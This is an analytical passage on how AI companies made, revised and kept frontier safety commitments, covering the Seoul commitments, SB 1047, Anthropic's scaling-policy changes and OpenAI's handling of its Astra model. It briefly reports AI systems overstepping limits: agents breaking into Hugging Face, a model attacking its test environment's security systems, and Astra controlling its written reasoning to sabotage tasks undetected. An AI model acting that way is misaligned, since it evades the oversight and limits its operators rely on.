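Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework by the summit in France the following February. The company had to name thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If safeguards couldn't keep the risk below the thresholds, the company committed not to develop or deploy the model at all.

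Companies with very different beliefs made this promise to stop. But each company set its own thresholds, with outside advice, and judged for itself whether a model had reached them. It could also change its approach later if it published its reasons. In the model, *C* was small because a skeptical company could sign without endorsing anyone else's view of what was dangerous, and *V* was small because it could put the threshold wherever it liked.

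The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) collects statements from the signatories, including two skeptics, neither of whom mentioned stopping. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, welcomed the industry's attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and wanted to prioritize the risks "most likely to create problems". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, promoted Meta's open release of its models.

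Ten of the original sixteen signatories eventually published frameworks, by METR's count: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul signing, so the signing can have prompted at most seven of them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

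Some companies published frameworks that didn't repeat the promise to stop. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only six of the sixteen had set conditions for halting development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment, including xAI, which used numerical tests such as whether its model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) had judged that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise.

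Cohere is the clearest example of a skeptic that signed the commitments readily and then wrote a framework based on its own view of the risks, as the commitments allowed. The framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting anything. Gomez had more or less announced this approach at Seoul.

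### California's attempt at a law

SB 1047, a California bill from the same year, would have given companies much less discretion. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to hold a model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

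OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. In a letter that August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle AI risks to national security. He did not call the harms speculative. Google and Meta focused on practical problems and developers' liability, and Meta also worried about its effect on open release. LeCun was the most vocal in arguing that the danger was not real, describing existential risk as an illusion spread by a few think tanks.

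Anthropic wanted changes too. In July it asked legislators not to allow enforcement before any harm had occurred, and to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk, whose company had not yet published a framework, said California should probably pass it.

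So belief in the danger didn't reliably lead to support. Altman and Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement, yet OpenAI and Google ended up on the same side as Meta. Doubt didn't lead to support either, even though a company that thought catastrophe extremely unlikely could expect the ban on dangerous models never to affect it.

The likely reason is that much of the bill's burden didn't depend on *p*. Companies would have faced audits, paperwork and legal exposure whether or not a dangerous capability ever arrived. This is a problem for the proposal to get a binding promise from doubters, because they have the least reason to accept the parts that make it binding.

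### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it "safely and controllably". More than 32,000 people had signed by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

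No head of a leading AI company signed the Superintelligence Statement. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement*, written some months later, urged Musk, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and the head of Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, to sign. It pointed out that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said they would slow down if they could or wished they had more time.

Their absence fits the idea that the window closes as a capability gets closer. The statement's preamble noted that many leading companies were aiming to build superintelligence within a decade. Even Meta had changed its view, with Zuckerberg writing in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". But their absence can't show whether a doubtful company would have signed, because by then it would have been hard to find one among the five.

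Some people outside the companies objected to the statement even though they doubted the capability was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, didn't expect even AGI any time soon, yet he treated the statement as a call to stop AI altogether. Mowshowitz found this odd, because a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect development for years if the critics' own forecasts were right. If people give up little by agreeing to limit a capability they don't expect soon, these critics should have been willing to sign.

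Their reasons had little to do with what they would lose by giving up superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought that enforcing the ban would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had rejected superintelligence forever. He worried about the condition that developers first establish safety, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, since he assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. A condition can make a promise easier for a company to accept, but it can also draw attention to what enforcing the promise would require.

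### Other reasons to sign

All five companies signed at Seoul, Anthropic and Musk gave SB 1047 cautious support, and none of the five heads signed the superintelligence statement. Differences between the requests explain these responses better than differences in belief. The companies controlled the terms at Seoul, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed terms on them, and the statement asked them to give up a goal they were already pursuing.

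Vague wording is probably a large part of why companies agreed to the Seoul commitments. On a 2023 question, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 10% chance that three or more leading AI companies would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Whether the Seoul commitments count depends on whether a limit that each company defines for itself constrains anything.

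Companies may also sign voluntary commitments to head off regulation. If so, a skeptical company has a reason to sign that doesn't depend on how remote the capability looks. But Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the Seoul commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Bengio said regulation would have to accompany them. Within months, the fight over SB 1047 became an early test of whether the commitments would lead to regulation, and three of the companies that had signed at Seoul opposed the bill.

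Hiring makes it harder to interpret the order in which companies published the first frameworks. Amodei and other founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they recruited people who shared their concerns. A promise to pause mattered more to that workforce than it would have to Meta's. Anthropic may therefore have had a larger *B* as well as a different view of the danger, and the order of publication doesn't show how much each one mattered.

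Bad publicity may have mattered as well. On May 17, 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products there. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments four days later. It already had a framework and might well have signed anyway, but the criticism may have given it another reason to make a public safety promise. Public opinion isn't always enough, though. The Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64% support for its proposed ban on superintelligence and only 5% for the status quo, yet no company head signed the proposal.

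### What a skeptic would accept after a change of mind

Some people reject restraint because they consider the risk silly, speculative or extremely unlikely. Carlsmith suggests asking them what their attitude would be if they changed their minds, and what it would take to change them.

An advocate could put this to a company before asking it to sign anything. The company wouldn't have to concede that the danger was real, which lowers *C*. If it named the evidence that would persuade it and the limit it would then accept, it would have drafted an if-then commitment in its own words. If it said that no evidence would persuade it to accept any limit, the advocate would learn that its objection wasn't about likelihood. This was already clear in OpenAI's case, because its letter on SB 1047 objected to a state law without disputing the danger.

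Meta shows why it would help to have companies put in writing what limits they would accept if they came to think a capability was near. In 2023 Clegg called the models Meta was releasing "quite stupid". By July 2025 Zuckerberg thought superintelligence was in sight, and he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks and careful about which models it released openly. That was a real concession from a company so attached to open release, but it fell far short of a ban. If Meta had said in 2023 what limits it would accept in that situation, outsiders could have compared that statement with Zuckerberg's. They still could not have enforced it, and Axios reported in July 2026 that Meta was among the companies that had retreated from earlier commitments.

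The question also applies to company heads who doubt that their rivals would ever slow down. Several say they would slow down themselves if they could. Another commenter on the post urging them to sign proposed stating explicitly that a signature would commit a company only if the rest of the world coordinated too. A head who expects that never to happen would expect to give up almost nothing by signing that version, and could carry on in the meantime without looking like a hypocrite.

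## What happened to safety frameworks when their thresholds came near

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, and the company never had to act on it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by Mowshowitz, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

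Anthropic had been changing the policy for some time before that. It had also kept one of its more expensive promises.

### Looser rules along the way

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety buffer that the tests were supposed to leave. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the short interval had led staff to run tests when they should have been improving them, and nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be.

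Anthropic also admitted breaking some of its own rules in the policy's first year. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed the tests to provide the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay, but it also relaxed both rules.

Version 2.0 also changed the capability thresholds. Under the 2023 policy, a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered level 3. Under version 2.0, it would trigger only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had first described, called for level 3 safeguards. But Anthropic also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

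Commitments about more remote dangers fared worse. On March 31, 2025, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to define level 4 before training a level 3 model, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It upgraded them in May, about when the original commitment, its only firm one about level 4, would have come due.

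On May 14, days before the upgrade, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who set out to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that very few employees could manage such a theft, and that people who wanted help with a weapon were more likely to find a wording that got past the safeguards.

### Level 3 arrives

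Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not shown that the model could do this, but it chose to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

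This is the clearest case of a company doing what it said it would. Anthropic had described level 3 in some detail in 2023, and it had the safeguards ready in time, so it didn't have to pause. Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up the work, because staff knew they couldn't launch new models without the safeguards. It also found that it could put them in place on its own "at reasonable costs".

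Anthropic never found out whether it had needed the safeguards. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

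When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can easily be cautious if that means running some classifiers. If it meant stopping work for an unknown length of time, the same uncertainty would give the company a reason to carry on. Uncertain results are also unlikely to persuade rivals or governments, and Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

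Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that a developer that stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them lets the least careful developers set the pace, and loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

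But Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected to be in that position.

Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the standards for higher levels at all. In a report, the research organization RAND had described a level of security that would stop the world's best-equipped spies, and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed security like that, but found that federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. It considered defining levels 4 and 5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of its own policy.

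Williams and Freund describe another, less obvious problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. If crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a reason not to notice that it has crossed it. This applies to any if-then commitment that leaves the company to do its own testing, and the incentive gets stronger as the required safeguards become more expensive. Anyone who wants a promise to stop therefore also needs someone other than the company to decide when it has reached the threshold.

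Williams and Freund point out that the old promise always included a competitor clause. The clause grew over time, and in 2026 Anthropic reversed it.

| Version | What Anthropic promised by default | How a rival's behavior could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a catastrophe |
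| October 2024 | The same | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Keep the existing safeguards, with no promise to pause | Anthropic would do more if its rivals did, or if it had a clear lead |

In 2024 Anthropic had also said that if it used the clause to relax its limits, it would admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 keeps a weaker form of this commitment. If Anthropic decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own share of the risk is small, it must publish that reasoning and describe what it has done to get governments to act. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve.

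### When Anthropic now promises to delay

An appendix to the current policy lists the situations in which Anthropic still commits to holding back. These situations involve what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

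Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is close to having one can make a strong argument of its own. Anthropic would then have to be at least as careful as those competitors before proceeding. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

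Anthropic's commitment to delay doesn't cover the case that worries people most. If Anthropic is one of three companies within a few months of each other, and one of the others publishes almost nothing about safety, then Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are being careful, so it has not promised to delay.

The promise about having a lead also weakens as Anthropic keeps it. If the company is six months ahead and holds back, its rivals catch up in about six months and the obligation ends. In the earlier cost model, both promises apply only where *V*, the cost of keeping the limit, is fairly low, because customers either have no equally capable rival to switch to or can switch only to rivals under similar restraint. That makes the promises more believable than the one they replaced, but less useful in a close race.

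Anthropic can still pause at other times, and it wrote in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Because this wording leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment, outsiders can't hold it to any particular action.

### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. He argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

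His critics reply that Anthropic's own staff gave them that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Odysseus, so that they couldn't give in to temptation later. Some had told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained publicly that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

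Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. Some had based decisions about working for or supporting the company partly on the policy. In the model, Anthropic received *B*, the benefit of signing, in 2023 and dropped the promise before it had to give up *V*. The promise may have been sincere, since time inconsistency can lead a company to break a promise it meant to keep.

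Critics and defenders disagree less about what Anthropic should have done next. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, so he thought the company was right to drop it, but that people should hold it to account for doing so. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he thought was better than quietly rewriting a rule just before a release. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026.

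Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they considered the old promise less valuable than it seemed. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a commitment it wouldn't follow, and they noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. But they also saw value in the old promise. While it stood, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a public scandal, and an actual pause would have been a strong signal that the danger was real. They doubted that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect, and they worried that other companies would treat the change as an excuse.

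### The threshold for automated research

In 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. It also published a report on whether the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic had earlier promised such reports for future models because it didn't want to rely on so subjective a judgment. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its framework, it removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, which it would now reach when AI doubled the pace of AI progress or when its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

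Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company that has doubled its pace must achieve in a single year.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again on July 8. The July change dealt with the case where progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools bring it back to where it was. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace isn't rising and may never rise. That makes sense if the aim is to detect the start of runaway recursive self-improvement, but it also means that AI could account for half of all progress at the company without the threshold being crossed.

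A week after that revision, Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold anyway. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's position as of July 15. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it "plausible" that the models had passed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not quite crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a company that had to stop at 2 would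 have had a strong incentive to settle on the lower figure.

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and Zinner found no separate announcement. One day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic based its decision on progress it expected from future models. It did not identify those models or give a date.

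To its credit, Anthropic didn't wait for proof. It had written the threshold so that an expected doubling would count. Past results show that progress has sped up only long after the research behind it is finished, and the company admitted in the same filing that it hadn't noticed an earlier acceleration until afterward.

Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, it must work on ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish what it finds. If it redacts important parts of a report on such models, an outside reviewer must see the full version. The appendix can also require a delay, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at or near that level can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

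Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic delayed its next training run. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports. Both steps went beyond what the policy required and what Mowshowitz (2026) expected in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he read the original prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. He also noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, which suggests how large *V* has become for the company.

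But Anthropic has not written the new restraints into its framework. On December 2, it still listed the July version as current, so it can end the pause without revising a policy or explaining the decision in a changelog. Amodei hopes to formalize the steps over time. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at serious cost to itself, though people may disagree about whether six weeks is long enough.

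### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and could further develop only those rated high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, kept two thresholds, High and Critical, and dropped the separate rating after safeguards. Before release, a model at the High level needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level needed them during development too, and OpenAI was to halt development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

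The 2025 version also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's 2024 clause, since it prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival.

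OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026, that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

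OpenAI's own posts confirm that it also paused training. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. (The pause that Constantin reports from September would be a later one.)

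OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the use being monitored. If the system flags what looks like a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. OpenAI stopped the training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident it had disclosed on July 21, so the pause probably came before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. In August, the company cited both the break-in and its conclusion about Astra to explain the pause. The break-in may have been enough on its own, in which case the framework's main contribution was the additional controls on Astra. People who would wait for visible danger before asking companies for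 limits can cite this pause as evidence at least as easily as people who would ask early.

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI had also decided that its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

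OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. One safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, had become weaker in the meantime. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning. When researchers instructed it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes do so undetected. OpenAI relied on evidence that the model was less inclined to misbehave.

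OpenAI says it followed its 2025 framework. We can't tell whether the release would have met the 2023 standard, because the company no longer rates a model's risk with safeguards in place. Under the 2023 standard, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards lowered the model's risk from Critical to Medium.

An outside test later supported OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical. On December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The successor's median cost was $168 per run. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether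 OpenAI was right to release Astra.

### Google DeepMind and a wider retreat

Google DeepMind had less to withdraw because it had promised less. Its 2024 framework allowed it to respond to a warning either by putting a model on hold or by adding precautions. In a second version, in February 2025, it recommended security levels for each threshold, but it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other developers did. Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

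Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking that spring. Google DeepMind tested more often, sped up its work on safeguards, and kept the model on the market. Its rules allowed this. According to Semafor, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested, around the time of version 3.0, that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, which fits this history. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on July 7 that the companies had backed away quietly. That is fair for some changes but hardly for version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so it has a stake in the answer. Its finding came two weeks before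 OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it could not take account of the pause or Astra.

### Which promises survived

The table sorts the main promises made by Anthropic and OpenAI. It leaves out Google DeepMind, which had kept its options open.

| Outcome | Promise | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Anthropic (2023): level 3 safeguards against misuse | Switched them on in May 2025 |
| Kept | Anthropic (2025): reports on possible sabotage by stronger models | Published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 |
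| Kept | Anthropic (2026): a Risk Report every three to six months | Published its second in August 2026 |
| Kept | Anthropic (2026): find more ways past its own safeguards than its outside testers can | Finished in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target |
| Kept, in OpenAI's judgment | OpenAI (2025): safeguards during the development of a Critical model | Held back work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
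| Altered | Anthropic (2023): tests every three months, with a fixed buffer | Moved to six months and dropped the fixed buffer |
| Altered | Anthropic (2024): level 3 security that covered most insiders | Excluded sophisticated insiders |
| Altered | OpenAI (2023): release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards | Replaced the rating with a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient |
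| Withdrawn | Anthropic (2023): define level 4 before training a level 3 model | Dropped it in March 2025 |
| Withdrawn | Anthropic (2025): a detailed safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Removed the threshold in February 2026 |
| Withdrawn | Anthropic (2023): pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped it in February 2026 |

Anthropic's goal of beating outside testers was typical of the promises that were kept. The company set it in February 2026, when it was moderately confident of success. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company then built an automated system and compared its results with those of outsiders who had been earning rewards for getting past Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. The task was difficult but well defined, and Anthropic could finish it without anyone else's cooperation.

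The other kept promises were similar in that a company could carry them out alone, within weeks or months, and then go on with its business. Level 3 safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell Claude Opus 4, and stricter controls allowed OpenAI to release Astra. In each case *V* was limited to some engineers' time, some computing power and at most a short delay. The promise to pause had no such limit, because nobody could say how long Anthropic would need to build the safeguards for level 4, or whether it could build them at all. The companies also judged for themselves whether they had done enough, which makes a promise easier to keep but also means that others can't check it as easily.

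How remote a capability looked when a company made its promise seems to have mattered less than whether the company went on to specify the safeguards. OpenAI first described its Critical level in 2023, well before any model came close, and still acted on a revised version when Astra arrived. By then it had written down what a Critical model could do and what had to be in place before work continued. Anthropic's level 4 was about as remote in 2023, but the company never specified what safeguards the level would require.

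## Earlier bargains over things thought remote

Anthropic's first safety framework is just over three years old, so it can't show how a promise about a remote possibility holds up over decades. OpenAI and Google made several such promises before chatbots turned AI into a huge business, and since at least 1899 governments have signed treaties about weapons they barely had. The parties rarely wrote down how likely they thought each possibility was, but their private emails, their arguments during negotiations and the terms they accepted give some idea.

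### A ceiling on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors, but it capped their returns. Under the terms in OpenAI (2019), first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. So it expected the cap to matter, but only in a future it described as uncertain.

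The size of a cap gives a rough clue to what investors believed. If the only possible results were the full 100-fold return and losing everything, an investor who cared only about money would need to think success was at least 1% likely. Real investments have results in between, and one early investor was a charitable foundation, which may have had other motives. But an investor could think OpenAI would probably fail and still find the terms attractive.

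Later investors negotiated their own caps. By 2021 Altman was putting the cap in "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times, as GeekWire reported from a trial in May 2026. If that was all or nothing too, Microsoft had to believe it had at least a 14% chance of getting it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Even so, a company that invests $13 billion on those terms can't think success very remote. The memo also had a footnote about a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which would loosen the cap and roughly double the return within four years.

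In May 2025 OpenAI proposed removing the profit cap. Altman said that demand for AI tools was far higher than OpenAI had expected, and that the new structure would make it easier to raise money and buy other companies (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI finished the restructuring on October 28, and its chair put the nonprofit's new stake at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Microsoft received an uncapped stake of roughly 27%, which it valued at about $135 billion (Microsoft, 2025), already more than the $92 billion in the memo.

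The nonprofit exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for about 26% of the company. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, adds that it will get more shares if OpenAI's valuation rises tenfold within 15 years. Leaving those shares aside, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI does fairly well and loses if it does spectacularly well. Suppose the caps added up to $500 billion, a figure invented for illustration. If OpenAI eventually pays out $600 billion, the nonprofit gets $156 billion instead of the $100 billion it would have received under the old terms. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the kind of outcome it designed the cap for, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9.5 trillion.

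Nobody broke a contract, and OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes". But the history fits what skeptics of early promises expect. Investors accepted the cap when huge profits were unlikely, and OpenAI removed it once those profits looked plausible and it needed more of their money.

### A contract that ended at AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The clause didn't stop anyone from building AGI, so it limited capabilities only in a loose sense.

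In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the clause's wording through several versions. The last row of the table draws on the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27.

| Date | What counted as AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's general definition | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Much the same |
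| October 2025 | An independent expert panel had to confirm OpenAI's declaration | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to confidential research methods. It kept its rights to models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI no longer affects the payments | Nothing. It keeps a nonexclusive license until 2032 and its revenue share until 2030, up to a total cap |

The earliest evidence of what Microsoft believed comes from emails its executives exchanged between August 2017 and January 2018 (Sherwood News, *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work*, 2026). One executive, Harry Shum, had visited OpenAI about a year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Another, Jason Zander, worried more that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and produce a big innovation there. The emails predate the contract by at least 18 months, but they show that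 Microsoft didn't expect AGI soon and was afraid of losing OpenAI to a competitor.

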